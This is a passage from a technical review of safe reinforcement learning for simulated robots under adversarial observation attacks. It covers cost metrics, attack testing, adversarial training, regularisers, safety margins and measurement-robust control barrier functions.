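The per-step rate can also miss harm. In the MetaDrive task, only speeding counts as a cost, so collisions and leaving the road end the episode without adding any. A car that hits a wall while obeying the speed limit can have a total cost and a per-step rate of zero. The crash appears only in the termination rate, where a tester must separate it from episodes that ended because the car had finished its task.

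One can instead count the missing steps as violations. For its physical robot, the same paper adds the steps remaining when the robot leaves the track to the violating steps and divides the total by 300. On that scale, the 80-step drone episode scores 0.80 and the full episode 0.09, so the order is right again. But a robot that drives perfectly for 90 steps and then leaves the track scores 0.70, and the score alone doesn't show whether it was speeding.

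"Violation rate" has other meanings too. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) uses it for the share of test episodes with at least one violation, and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses it for the share of training episodes that breach the constraint. Suppose a robot breaks the rule on exactly one step of every 300-step episode. Its violation rate is 0.3% if one counts steps, 100% if one counts episodes with any violation, and 0% if one counts episodes that exceed a budget of 5.

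### Policies that do too little

Zero cost under attack doesn't show that a policy can do its task safely, because a drone can stay under a speed limit by not moving. Liu and colleagues trained one set of Drone-Run policies to resist attacks, and these had zero cost under every attack but a mean clean reward of only 0.3, compared with 346 for the undefended policies. When they rank training methods by safety, they therefore exclude any method whose clean reward is below 30% of the undefended policies' reward.

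The 30% threshold is a convention, and it applies to the average reward of five trained policies, so individual policies can fail even when the method passes. One method in Ant-Run passed with an average reward of 383, or 55% of the undefended reward, but its standard deviation was 257, compared with less than 16 for the other methods that passed. Some of its five policies probably barely walked. It is safer to apply the threshold to each policy separately and to report the clean reward next to every cost.

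*SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for robot arms, divides violations by the number of events that could have led to one. If one policy drops two of the ten objects it grasps and another drops the only object it grasps, the second has fewer violations but a higher failure rate (100% versus 20%). For a car in Run, one could divide violations by the distance travelled. A stationary car would then have an undefined rate, which is better than giving it a perfect score.

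### Weak attacks and missing noise controls

A low cost under one attack may only mean that the attack was poor. Liu and colleagues trained Drone-Run policies on randomly perturbed observations. The policies' mean cost was 0.04 under the maximum-cost attack, but 33 under the maximum-reward attack and 31 under the action-difference attack on the riskiest states. The result to report is the highest cost that any attack caused.

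An average over attacks hides how much a single attack can raise the cost. For the undefended Ant-Run policies, Liu and colleagues report an average cost of 33, but the maximum-reward attack alone caused a cost of 121. According to the caption, the average covers five attacks, but the printed values match the mean of six results, including the one without an attack.

Testing at several radii also checks the attack. A larger radius can't lower the true worst-case cost, because the attacker can still choose the smaller perturbations. The fall from 55 to 43 in Drone-Circle therefore shows that the attack at a radius of 0.10 missed perturbations that cause a higher total cost. Apart from sampling error, the worst-case cost at 0.10 is at least 55.

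Comparing an attack with random noise of the same radius shows whether a policy is sensitive to errors in general or only to carefully chosen ones. In Ant-Circle, the maximum-reward attack raised the cost to 81, but noise raised it only to 4.9, so protecting the sensor data from tampering would help the ant a lot. In Drone-Run, the demonstration-guided attack raised the cost to 66, but noise raised it to 129, so protection from tampering alone wouldn't make the drone safe with sensor errors of that size. An attacker could also use any noise within the radius, so the drone's worst-case cost is at least about 129. A demonstration-guided attack that used the policy's gradients raised it to 267.

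Testing with noise alone can make a policy look safer than it is. The Car-Run policies that Liu and colleagues trained on random noise had a mean cost of 1.0 under noise but 184 under the maximum-cost attack.

### Variation over episodes and over trained policies

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks* tested only one policy per task in its main experiments. Its error bands therefore show how much the cost varied between episodes of that policy, but not how a policy trained with a different random seed would behave.

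Liu and colleagues trained five policies per method but reported one standard deviation across all 250 episodes, which mixes variation between policies with variation between episodes. For one training method in Car-Run, the mean cost under the maximum-cost attack was 25.7, with a standard deviation of 51.5. Nearly the same figures (25.8 and 51.6) would result if four policies had zero cost and the fifth had a cost of 129 in every episode. They would also result if all five policies had a cost of 129 in a fifth of their episodes and zero in the rest. Reporting a separate mean for each policy would distinguish these cases, which matters because a developer could discard the bad policy in the first case but would have no good policy to keep in the second.

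A developer releasing one policy must test it over many episodes, while someone recommending a training method must test many policies trained with it. If five policies from a method all pass, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of the method's policies that would fail is still 45%. Lowering that bound to 5% takes 59 policies that all pass.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that five training runs are almost always too few for strong claims, and that even 30 can be too few if the results are heavily skewed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) split ten policies trained with identical settings into two groups of five and found a statistically significant difference between the groups, which shows how easily five runs can mislead. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking, says that reliable confidence intervals need at least 100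 seeds per algorithm and environment.

Few laboratories can run each method a hundred times on the harder tasks. Training one policy on four processors took Liu and colleagues about four hours in Car-Run and seven days in Ant-Circle. At that rate, a hundred runs of one method in sequence would take 17 days in Car-Run and almost two years in Ant-Circle. A reasonable compromise is to use many seeds on the faster task and make only modest claims about the slower one.

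### Rare severe episodes

Because the budget limits only the average cost, a few episodes can be far worse. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) measures this with the conditional value at risk, which in its tests is the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes.

In a simulated navigation task with accurate observations and a cost budget of 25, Tetteh and Fleming found a method whose mean cost was about 20 but whose worst tenth of episodes averaged 204. Because costs are never negative, the worst tenth can average at most ten times the overall mean. This method was near that limit, so almost all its cost came from one episode in ten. Its mean return was also about zero, so its policies were not doing the task. They calculate the average of the worst tenth separately for each trained policy and call a method safe only if every policy's average is within the budget.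 The same calculation works on episodes under attack.

A test also needs more episodes when failures are rare. A policy that fails in 5.8% of its episodes would still complete 50 episodes without a violation in one test out of 20. If each failed episode has a cost of 200, that policy's mean cost is 11.6, more than twice a budget of 5. Ruling out a mean cost above 5 with 95% confidence takes 119 episodes without a violation.

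### A checklist and a worked verdict

A report on an attack test should include:

- the perturbation radius in physical units and the inputs it applies to
- every attack tried, its number of search steps, and the highest cost found at each radius
- results with accurate observations and with random noise of the same radius, from the same starting conditions
- the mean cost, the budget and the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes
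- the per-step violation rate, the mean episode length, and the termination rate by cause
- the reward with and without the attack, and the clean reward of an undefended policy
- the number of trained policies, the number of episodes for each, and separate results for each policy.

The following results are invented. Policies A and B control the same drone, with a budget of 5 and a limit of 300 steps. Each row covers 200 episodes, and every episode that ends early ends in a crash. An undefended policy earns a clean reward of 510.

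| Policy and condition | Reward | Mean cost | Worst tenth | Mean steps | Violations per step | Ended early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, accurate observations | 500 | 1.0 | 6 | 300 | 0.003 | 0% |
| A, random noise | 430 | 12 | 45 | 270 | 0.044 | 15% |
| A, strongest attack found | 110 | 14 | 40 | 50 | 0.28 | 96% |
| B, accurate observations | 420 | 0.2 | 2 | 300 | 0.001 | 0% |
| B, random noise | 415 | 1.5 | 9 | 300 | 0.005 | 0% |
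| B, strongest attack found | 440 | 24 | 60 | 300 | 0.08 | 0% |

Under attack, policy A breaks the rule on 28% of the steps it flies, compared with 8% for policy B. A's mean cost is still lower, 14 against 24, because it crashes after 50 steps on average and has less time to break the rule. Its cost also increases less from the clean level. Random noise alone raises A's cost to more than twice its budget and makes it crash in 15% of episodes, so A is unfit for use with sensor errors of this size even without an attack.

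B earns 82% of the undefended reward, so its low clean cost doesn't come from standing still. Under noise its mean cost is 1.5, well within the budget, but its worst tenth averages 9. B passes if the budget applies only to the mean and the real errors resemble the test noise. It fails if the budget must also hold for the worst tenth, or if an attacker can reach the sensor data. The attack raises B's cost to 24 and its reward by 5%, so an operator who watched only the reward would not notice the violation.

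## Training against a cost-aware attacker

A developer whose policy fails an attack test can retrain it with adversarial training, in which an attacker perturbs the observations so that the policy learns to keep its cost within the budget even when they are false. Liu and colleagues did this with their maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks. At the perturbation radius used in training, the retrained policies had far lower cost under attack than undefended policies, but they stayed within the budget in only some tasks and lost between 10% and 56% of their clean reward.

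### The training loop

The method is PPO-Lagrangian with an attacker placed between the simulator and the policy. One round of training goes like this:

1. Run episodes under attack. In each true state $s$, the attacker computes a false observation $\nu(s)$, the policy acts on it, and the simulator records the true next state, the reward and the cost.
2. Update the policy with the PPO-Lagrangian loss, using the false observations as its inputs. Adjust the cost weight $\lambda$ according to the cost of these attacked episodes.
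3. Update the attacker's critics, $Q_r$ and $Q_c$, on the true states from the same episodes.
4. Enlarge the perturbation radius a little, until it reaches its final value $\epsilon$.
5. Rebuild the attacker from the new policy, critics and radius, and start the next round.

The policy update has to use the perturbed observations. PPO changes the probability of an action given the observation that led to it, and the policy chose its action after receiving $\nu(s)$. An update based on the true state $s$ would adjust the policy's response to an observation it never received.

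Because $\lambda$ is updated using attacked episodes, it keeps rising while the cost under attack is above 5, even if the policy would be safe with accurate observations. The trained policies are therefore very cautious when there is no attack. Liu and colleagues trained twelve sets of policies this way, using two attacks in each of six tasks. Nine sets had a mean cost of zero without an attack, and the highest was 1.2.

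The radius starts small because a strong attacker at the beginning can keep the policy from exploring. One can see why from the training objective, which has the form

$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\big(\text{reward term} - \lambda \times \text{cost term}\big).$$

If the attack keeps the cost over budget in the first rounds, $\lambda$ rises quickly. At $\lambda = 9$, reward has a tenth of the total weight. Standing still then becomes attractive, because it incurs no cost and false observations do little harm to a policy that ignores them. Once the policy stops moving, its episodes contain no fast, safe driving to learn from. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar danger in ordinary reinforcement learning, where too strong an attack makes the task unsolvable and removes the reward signal the agent needs to improve. Liu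 and colleagues report no training runs that start at full attack strength, so it is unclear how much the gradual increase contributes to their results.

The attacker has to search for a false observation at every training step, which takes up to 10 milliseconds. Car-Run training has 100 rounds of 40,000 steps, so the searches alone could take up to 11 hours on one processor. Ant-Circle training has 800 rounds of 80,000 steps, so they could take up to about a week. This is practical in a simulator, but training a physical robot this way would mean deliberately making it break its safety rules thousands of times.

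### The smoothness regulariser

A smoothness regulariser leaves the episodes alone and changes the training loss. Zhang and colleagues developed it for ordinary reinforcement learning, and Liu and colleagues adapted it to PPO-Lagrangian under the name SA-PPOL. The policy collects its episodes with accurate observations. Afterwards, the attacker computes a false observation for each recorded state, and the loss to be minimised becomes

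$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{PPO-Lag}}(\theta) + \beta\, D_{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot|s)\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|\nu(s))\big].$$

The added term penalises the policy, with strength $\beta$, for acting differently on the false state $\nu(s)$ than on the true state $s$. Training uses the action distribution for $s$ as a fixed target and changes only the response to $\nu(s)$. Liu and colleagues tried three versions, which compute $\nu(s)$ with the action-difference, maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks.

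This loss does not measure the cost of an attacked episode. The cost weight depends only on clean episodes, so a policy can meet the budget in training, react only mildly to false observations, and still exceed the speed limit when those reactions add up.

The penalty also has a loophole, because training can lower it by making the policy more random without making the mean action less sensitive to perturbations. The divergence between Gaussian policies shrinks as their variance grows, so a shift of 0.1 in the mean action gives a penalty of 0.5 at a standard deviation of 0.1 but only 0.125 at 0.2.

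In several tasks, the regularised policies barely learned to move. With the maximum-reward version, the drone in Run hardly moved, and the ant in Run earned a reward of 114 instead of 703. Both the maximum-cost and maximum-reward versions failed completely for the ant in Circle. According to Liu and colleagues, this happens because the maximum-reward attack finds false observations on which the policy takes a more rewarding action, and the penalty then trains the policy to replace that action with the less rewarding one it takes in the true state. They expect the same from the maximum-cost attack, because costly actions are often rewarding in these tasks.

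This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The car learned both of its tasks with the maximum-reward version, earning 549 in Run and 420 in Circle, although speeding and leaving the safe strip are just as tempting for a car. The comparison with adversarial training may also be uneven. The regulariser's pseudocode has no step that gradually enlarges the radius, and the published training settings don't include a value for $\beta$. A weaker penalty or a gradual increase in the radius might have avoided some of the failures.

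### Results at the radius used in training

The table gives the mean clean reward and, after the slash, the highest mean cost that any of the five attacks caused. Each mean covers five trained policies, with 50 episodes per policy. The perturbation radius in both training and testing was 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the drone and the ant. The cost limit was 5.

| Training | Car-Run | Drone-Run | Ant-Run | Car-Circle | Drone-Circle | Ant-Circle |
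|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 561 / 184 | 346 / 79 | 703 / 121 | 447 / 89 | 707 / 42 | 187 / 81 |
| Random noise | 557 / 184 | 343 / 33 | 698 / 81 | 430 / 104 | 729 / 33 | 140 / 55 |
| Regulariser, action difference | 534 / 14 | 339 / 57 | 700 / 123 | 436 / 126 | 600 / 73 | 198 / 82 |
| Regulariser, maximum cost | 552 / 3.3 | 223 / 23 | 383 / 39 | 439 / 91 | 480 / 55 | 0.7 / 0 |
| Regulariser, maximum reward | 549 / 26 | 0.3 / 0 | 114 / 9.6 | 420 / 99 | 336 / 52 | 0.6 / 0 |
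| Adversarial, maximum cost | 506 / 0.02 | 263 / 13.5 | 615 / 5.3 | 270 / 9.0 | 310 / 11.2 | 122 / 9.0 |
| Adversarial, maximum reward | 498 / 0.04 | 226 / 6.6 | 596 / 1.6 | 275 / 2.2 | 358 / 12.3 | 123 / 5.7 |

Adversarial training gave the lowest cost in every task, excluding policies that hardly moved. In Car-Circle, the cost under the maximum-reward attack fell from 89 to 9.0 for policies trained against the maximum-cost attack, and to 1.7 for those trained against the maximum-reward attack. It fell from 121 to 5.3 and 1.6, respectively, in Ant-Run, and from 79 to 13.5 and 6.6 in Drone-Run. Attacks using weighted mixtures of the two objectives never raised the car policies' mean cost above 0.8.

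Adversarial training greatly reduced cost but did not always bring it within the limit of 5. Policies trained against the maximum-reward attack stayed within the limit under all five attacks in three of the six tasks (Car-Run, Ant-Run and Car-Circle), while those trained against the maximum-cost attack did so only in Car-Run. Training against the maximum-reward attack therefore worked better overall, even though that attack's objective does not include cost. This may be because the reward critic guides the attacker's search better, so the policy encounters harmful perturbations more often in training.

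Adversarially trained policies earned less clean reward, and the size of the loss depended heavily on the task. It was 10% to 15% for the car and the ant in Run, 24% to 35% for the drone in Run, and 34% to 56% in Circle. In Car-Circle, the clean reward fell from 447 to about 270.

Much of this loss appears only when nobody is attacking. In Run, the maximum-cost attack raised the reward of the car trained against it to within 1.4% of what the undefended car earns without an attack. The reward of the ant trained the same way rose from 615 to 675. This is probably because these policies learned to expect false readings that push them towards the limit. A car trained with speed readings up to 0.05 too low aims for a lower reading, so it drives slower than necessary when the reading is right. Adding clean episodes to the training wouldn't remove this loss, because a memoryless policy can't tell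 from a single reading whether it is false and has to respond the same way in both cases.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the regularised technique does not work well for safe reinforcement learning, but their Car-Run results are an exception. In that task, the version with the maximum-cost attack kept the mean cost at 3.3 or below under every attack and lost 1.6% of the reward, compared with 10% for adversarial training. A developer who only needs the mean to stay under 5 would prefer it. But the standard deviation of its cost was 5.7, so some episodes were well over 5, while the adversarially trained cars had almost no violations. The original version, with the action-difference attack, kept its reward in most tasks but offered little protection. In Car-Circle, its highest cost was 126, more than that of the undefended policies.

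Training on random noise did little against optimised attacks. In Car-Circle, it even raised the cost under the action-difference attack from 4.9 to 104. But it worked well against random noise, keeping the mean cost at 3.7 or below in five of the six tasks, whereas the undefended policies exceeded 14 in four of them. In the sixth task, Drone-Circle, the cost was still over budget at 7.3. The reward loss was 4% or less in every task except Ant-Circle, where it was 25%. This defence is a sensible first choice for a machine whose sensor data nobody can tamper with, provided the training noise resembles the real errors.

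Adversarial training also worked with FOCOPS, the other on-policy method that Liu and colleagues tried. In Car-Circle, FOCOPS policies trained against the maximum-reward attack had a mean cost of at most 1.6 under the attacks tested and a clean reward of 306, slightly above the 304 of undefended FOCOPS policies. They also had higher reward and lower cost than the adversarially trained PPO-Lagrangian policies. So robustness at this radius doesn't require a reward as low as 270, and part of the drop in reward seems to come from the training method rather than the task. In Car-Run, adversarial training lowered the highest cost from 27 to 0.6 and the reward from 509 to between 473 and 487.

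### When passing the training attack guarantees safety

In Remark 1, Liu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to train against the maximum-cost attack. A policy that stays within the cost budget under this attack also stays within it under every perturbation of the same radius, but only if the attacker is exactly optimal.

The attacker used in training is weaker than the worst case because its cost critic estimates future costs as if observations were accurate from the next step on, and its gradient search can miss the worst perturbation. The policy trains only against the perturbations this attacker finds, so it can learn to resist them and still be vulnerable to others.

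In the published results, the Drone-Run policies trained against the maximum-cost attack had a mean cost of 3.0 under that attack, which is within the budget, but 13.5 under the maximum-reward attack at the same radius. If the maximum-cost attacker had been optimal for each policy, no other attack at that radius could have raised the mean above 3.0. Discounting can't explain the difference, because a total of 13.5 would still be worth about 8.2 after discounting even if every violation had come on the last step of a 100-step episode. In four other tasks, policies trained the same way had costs of 0.9 to 2.2 under the maximum-cost attack and 5.3 to 11.2 under the maximum-reward attack.

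Remark 1 gives a different guarantee for the maximum-reward attack. If the policy's cost under this attack is within the budget, no perturbation of the same radius can turn it into a tempting policy. This holds for an optimal attacker, because a policy within the budget earns at most as much as the best constrained policy, and no other perturbation yields more reward. But even an optimal attacker gives no guarantee about cost under other perturbations, because a policy that isn't tempting can still break the budget while earning little. In Drone-Circle, the policies trained against the maximum-reward attack had a cost of 2.4 under that attack. Under the action-difference attack, their cost rose to 12.3 while their reward fell from 358 to 315.

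One weakness of the training attacker is easy to reduce. In the published loop, the cost critic learns from attacked episodes, but its target still assumes that the policy will see the true next state. Replacing the target with

$$c + \gamma\, Q_c'(s', a'), \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot|\nu(s')),$$

makes the critic estimate future cost with the attacker still present. ($Q_c'$ is a slowly updated copy of the critic, which keeps the target stable.) This would bring the attacker closer to the worst case, but the search would remain approximate, so a policy that passes would still have no proof of safety.

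### A re-test with a different attack

Liu and colleagues released their trained policies. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* tested the defended ones with its own attack, which learns from recordings of safe episodes and has no access to the policy's weights. The results look almost opposite to those of Liu and colleagues. Each cell in the table gives one policy's mean episode cost over 50 episodes at a radius of 0.10.

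| Training | Car-Circle | Drone-Circle | Drone-Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Adversarial, maximum cost | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Adversarial, maximum reward | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Regulariser, action difference | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Regulariser, maximum cost | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Regulariser, maximum reward | 31.3 | 13.8 | excluded, clean return near zero |

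The adversarially trained policies went far over the cost budget in all three tasks, while the policy regularised with the maximum-cost attack had almost no violations in two of them. The paper concludes that regularisation reduces the cost incurred under attack and that adversarial training gives inconsistent protection.

The training radius explains most of the trouble with adversarial training. According to the published settings, the car trained at a radius of 0.05 and the drone at 0.025, but the re-test used 0.10, which is twice the car's radius and four times the drone's. The method does not guarantee safety against errors larger than those used in training. A car that has learned to leave room for a speed error of 0.05 can still break the limit when the error is 0.10. The researchers also ran the attack at 0.05, which would have been a direct check for the car, but they report the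 cost of each defended policy only at 0.10.

Some of the protection carried over to larger perturbations, as long as these were random. In Car-Circle, policies trained on perturbed observations incurred costs between 0.1 and 15 under random perturbations at the larger radius, compared with 48 for the undefended policy.

The Drone-Run column is also misleading, because a weak attack on the undefended drone makes the adversarially trained policies look less safe by comparison. The undefended policy had a cost of only 66, against 108 and 210 for the defended ones, but the attack had reached 267 when it had access to the undefended policy's gradients. The figures therefore don't show whether adversarial training improved on the undefended drone's true worst case. The episodes also lasted 300 steps, compared with 100 in training, so a cost of 210 means a violation on 70% of the steps.

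The good results for the regularised car are more suspect. Liu and colleagues had earlier tested five Car-Circle policies with the same kind of regulariser at half the radius, and the maximum-cost attack raised their mean cost to 91, with a standard deviation of 17 over all episodes. This spread is too small for any of the five to have been safe. If one policy's mean cost is $m$ and the other four bring the average to 91, the standard deviation is at least $(91-m)/2$, so $m$ can't be lower than about 57. Yet the re-test found a cost of 0.8 at twice the radius, where the attacker has strictly more options.

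Unless the released policy came from a different training run, its worst-case cost at 0.10 is at least about 57, and the new attack produced very little of that. The version that used the policy's gradients produced a cost of only 7.5. The results for the car regularised with the maximum-reward attack conflict in the same way. By the same calculation, its cost at a radius of 0.05 should be at least 53, but the re-test found 31 at 0.10. The Car-Circle re-test therefore shows that this attack works badly against regularised policies, for reasons that remain unclear, but it doesn't show that regularisation is the better defence.

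The regularised policy's zero cost is easier to believe in Drone-Run. The costs of the five original policies varied enough that one of them could have been safe, but the paper reports that lower attack costs came with lower clean returns. The drone's clean return was 553, against 1,137 without a defence. A drone that earns half the return in Run flies at roughly half the speed, so an attack would have to nearly double its speed to break the limit.

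With only one policy per cell, chance could also have affected any of these results. Liu and colleagues' Drone-Run policies trained against the maximum-reward attack had a mean clean reward of 226 with a standard deviation of 74, so individual policies must have differed a great deal.

Keeping the recordings of a defended policy secret would not protect it. The researchers repeated the attack using recordings of the undefended policies, and it did more harm than random noise in 40 of 54 combinations of task, defence and radius. For three of the nine policies trained on perturbed observations, these recordings produced a stronger attack than the policy's own recordings did at every radius. The table therefore understates how vulnerable those three are.

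*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks* also tested a defence that leaves the policy unchanged and corrupts the recordings instead. The defence either adds noise to the recorded observations or actions, or replaces a quarter or half of the episodes with random behaviour. It lowered the cost caused by the attack in 14 of 15 cases in Drone-Circle and made little difference in Car-Circle. In Drone-Run, it raised that cost to between 2.4 and 25 times its original level at radii up to 0.10. Where the defence worked, it also made the recordings much less useful to legitimate users. In Drone-Circle, a policy trained to imitate the corrupted recordings earned a reward of at most 387, compared with 740 for one trained on the originals.

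### Training for more than one radius

Schott and colleagues directly tested how policies handle errors of a different size from those in training. They used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and attacks that lower its reward. Policies trained at one fixed radius did well at that radius but not at much smaller or larger ones. Policies trained at randomly drawn radii were robust over a wider range. The experiment had three training runs per setting and did not measure safety cost, but it supports the simplest reading of the re-test, that adversarial training mainly protects against errors of the size it used.

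Their own method varies the strength of the attack from state to state. An agent crossing a narrow bridge may have no way to succeed if its observations are badly wrong, while the same error in open country does little harm. They therefore limit the attack so that a fraction $\alpha$ of the reward at stake remains attainable:

$$Q_{\text{attacked}} \ge Q_{\text{worst}} + \alpha\,(Q_{\text{clean}} - Q_{\text{worst}}).$$

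Each $Q$ is the expected future reward of the best policy under the condition named. If this reward is 100 without an attack and 20 under the strongest one, $\alpha = 0.6$ means that the best policy under the chosen attack must still be able to expect at least 68. The best policies are unknown, so the method uses a slowly updated copy of the current policy and a critic that predicts its reward for each attack strength. The method searches for the largest strength that meets this reward threshold, then draws the strength it uses at random around that scale so that the critic also learns about weaker and stronger attacks.

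Intermediate values of $\alpha$, from 0.3 to 0.7, worked best. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the policy received more reward than policies trained with fixed or random radii, both with and without an attack.

The condition only protects reward, so it would not be enough for a constrained policy. A speeding car can still earn plenty of reward, so an attack could satisfy the condition while leaving no policy that stays within the cost budget. A version for safe reinforcement learning would also have to limit the attack so that some policy can still meet the budget. That might help with the early collapse into standing still, but it would weaken the attacker in exactly the states where staying safe is hardest, so the final test would still have to use the full perturbation radius.

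### Off-policy training and a hybrid car

Adversarial training needs a great deal of data, especially when the attacker is itself a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The usual scheme alternates between training the agent and training the attacker, each with its own episodes, which roughly doubles the number of steps. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, remove the attacker's separate training. Their attacker's reward is the negative of the agent's, so a critic that estimates the agent's reward under the worst perturbations also provides all the information needed to construct the attack. They also soften the attack by penalizing the attacker for departing from a reference distribution, such as uniform noise over the allowed set, so that it does not always choose the single worst observation.

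The method builds on soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm that reuses old experience. It does part of the off-policy adversarial training that Liu and colleagues had left to future work, but Nakanishi and colleagues train for reward alone. An attacker meant to cause violations has a different objective from one meant to lower the reward, so the reward critic would no longer serve both the policy and the attacker. A constrained version would need a cost critic that assumes the worst perturbation at every later step, and that critic would have to stay accurate while both the policy and the cost weight change.

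*Constrained Optimal Fuel Consumption of HEV* (Yan and Sun, 2024) applies the methods of Liu and colleagues to a simulated Toyota hybrid car on a standard European driving cycle. The policy earns reward by using less fuel. Its cost is how far the battery's charge lies outside an allowed band, which narrows towards a target value at the start and end of the trip. Without this constraint, the policy could save fuel on a single trip by draining the battery.

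Observations in this problem contain errors even without an attacker. A car cannot measure its battery charge directly, so it estimates the charge from voltage, current and internal resistance, all of which vary with temperature and driving conditions. The planned speed from a map service also differs from the speed driven. Yan and Sun consider random errors realistic for today's vehicles and the optimised attacks unlikely, though possible if the controller runs in the cloud and receives observations over a network.

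The paper compares seven training approaches under five kinds of perturbation and reports that six solve the problem. Training may be easier here than in Run and Circle because the cost grows with the distance from the band. A critic can therefore distinguish a slight violation from a severe one, whereas a cost of 0 or 1 per step gives the same signal for both. The training loop as printed collects the attacked episodes once, before the first round, but PPO needs fresh episodes from the current policy in every round, so anyone reproducing the work should check the loop against the original.

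## Safety margins, worst-case cost estimates and certificates

Adversarial training prepares a policy for the perturbations that one particular attacker finds. Other defences use a bound on the observation error instead of a simulated attacker. They range from adding a small safety margin to proving that no perturbation up to a given radius can lead the policy into an unsafe state.

### Tighter budgets and larger keep-out distances

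To add a safety margin, a developer can train the policy with a lower cost budget, or with a stricter speed or distance limit than the real one.

Lowering the training budget does little for a policy already well within it. The undefended Car-Run policies had a mean cost of 0.16 against a budget of 5, so a training budget of 1 would probably have changed nothing, and the attack would still have added 184. A lower budget helps when the policy's cost is already close to the budget and observation errors add little to it. In Ant-Circle, random noise and the action-difference attacks raised the mean cost from 4.5 to at most 5.3, so a training budget of 4 might have kept it below 5. In Drone-Circle, noise alone added almost 10, more than the whole budget.

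A stricter limit works better because it moves the robot's true state away from the unsafe region. In Run, the training cost could count every step above a speed of 1.40, while the tests still count steps above 1.50. The policy then learns to drive just below 1.40, so errors must raise its speed by more than 0.1 before the real cost rises.

For a keep-out distance, one can calculate the margin. Take a robot that must not cross a marked line. Its position reading can be wrong by up to 0.25 m, and up to 0.2 s can pass between a measurement and the moment the brakes respond, including the wait for the next reading. If the robot drives straight at the line at 1.5 m/s, it may be 0.25 m closer than the reading shows, and it covers another 0.30 m before it reacts:

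$$\text{extra distance} = 0.25 + 1.5 \times 0.2 = 0.55\ \text{m}.$$

With a deceleration of 3 m/s², braking takes another $1.5^2/(2\times 3) = 0.375$ m, so the robot has to start braking when the reading is 0.925 m. A policy trained in a simulator without errors or delays already allows for braking, so the keep-out distance only has to increase by 0.55 m. If the simulator includes the delay, 0.25 m is enough.

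Only the robot's speed towards the line affects the margin it needs. A robot that drives along the line and drifts towards it at 0.1 m/s needs an extra 0.27 m. Letting the training margin grow with the approach speed is therefore better than using 0.55 m everywhere, which would leave no room in a passage 1 m wide.

The calculation fails if the policy estimates its speed from the same faulty positions. Two readings taken 0.1 s apart, each wrong by 0.25 m in opposite directions, produce a speed error of 5 m/s. The calculation also assumes that the policy brakes whenever the reading shows that it should, and a neural network trained only on accurate observations may not.

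The best evidence that such a margin protects a policy comes from the slow FOCOPS cars in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, which had a margin by accident. Their cost stayed at zero up to a radius of 0.10, even when the attacker had access to their gradients, and rose to between 29 and 68 at 0.20. We would expect this pattern if a margin prevented violations until the errors exceeded it. But the paper reports no critic-based attack on these cars, and the FOCOPS cars of Liu and colleagues went over budget at 0.05, so driving more slowly is not always enough.

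### Barrier functions with a known measurement error

A control barrier function turns a margin into a rule that a program can enforce at every moment. It is a function $h$ of the state that is positive in safe states, zero on the boundary and negative in unsafe states. In its simplest form, the rule is $\dot{h} \ge -\alpha h$, where $\dot{h}$ is the rate of change of $h$ and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The robot may approach the boundary, but only more and more slowly. A safety filter takes the action that a controller proposes and replaces it with the closest action that satisfies the rule.

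The ordinary rule requires the true state. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, adapt it to a robot that has only an estimate $\hat{x}$, with an error of at most $\epsilon$. The robot moves according to $\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $u$ is the control input, and the rule becomes

$$\nabla h(\hat{x})^{\top}\big[f(\hat{x}) + g(\hat{x})u\big] - \epsilon\,\big(L_f + L_\alpha + L_g\|u\|\big) \ge -\alpha h(\hat{x}).$$

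The constants $L_f$, $L_\alpha$ and $L_g$ bound how fast $\nabla h^{\top} f$, $\alpha h$ and $\nabla h^{\top} g$ can change with the state. Multiplied by $\epsilon$, they bound how much the estimate can overstate safety.

Suppose a robot sets its speed $u$ towards a wall directly, and $h$ is its distance $d$ from the wall. Without errors the rule is $u \le \alpha d$, so with $\alpha = 1$ per second the robot may approach at 1 m/s from a distance of 1 m. Here $L_f$ and $L_g$ are zero and $L_\alpha = \alpha$. With an error of up to 0.25 m, the rule is therefore

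$$u \le \alpha(\hat{d} - 0.25).$$

The robot stops when the reading is 0.25 m, which is the position part of the margin calculated above. The theory assumes the controller acts continuously, so the engineer must still add the distance travelled during the reaction delay. On machines where the effect of an input depends on the state, $L_g$ is positive and the rule also discourages large inputs, because their effect is harder to predict from an uncertain estimate.

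A filter of this kind can correct a trained policy's actions however strongly the policy reacts to false observations. It requires an accurate model of how the machine moves, a valid limit on the estimation error and the three constants. A single measurement must also be enough to determine the whole state.

An action that satisfies the rule must exist as well. Dean and colleagues prove that one does if, in every safe state,

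$$\epsilon < \max\left\{\frac{\|\nabla h^{\top} g\|}{2L_g},\; \frac{\nabla h^{\top} f + \alpha h}{2(L_f + L_\alpha)}\right\}.$$

The formula requires that either the input has a strong enough influence on $h$ or the machine stays safe without any input. The proof allows inputs of any size, so a real motor may be too weak even where the formula is satisfied. In practice, the program often lets the filter break the rule slightly, at a penalty, so that it always finds an action. The guarantee does not cover the times when the filter does this.

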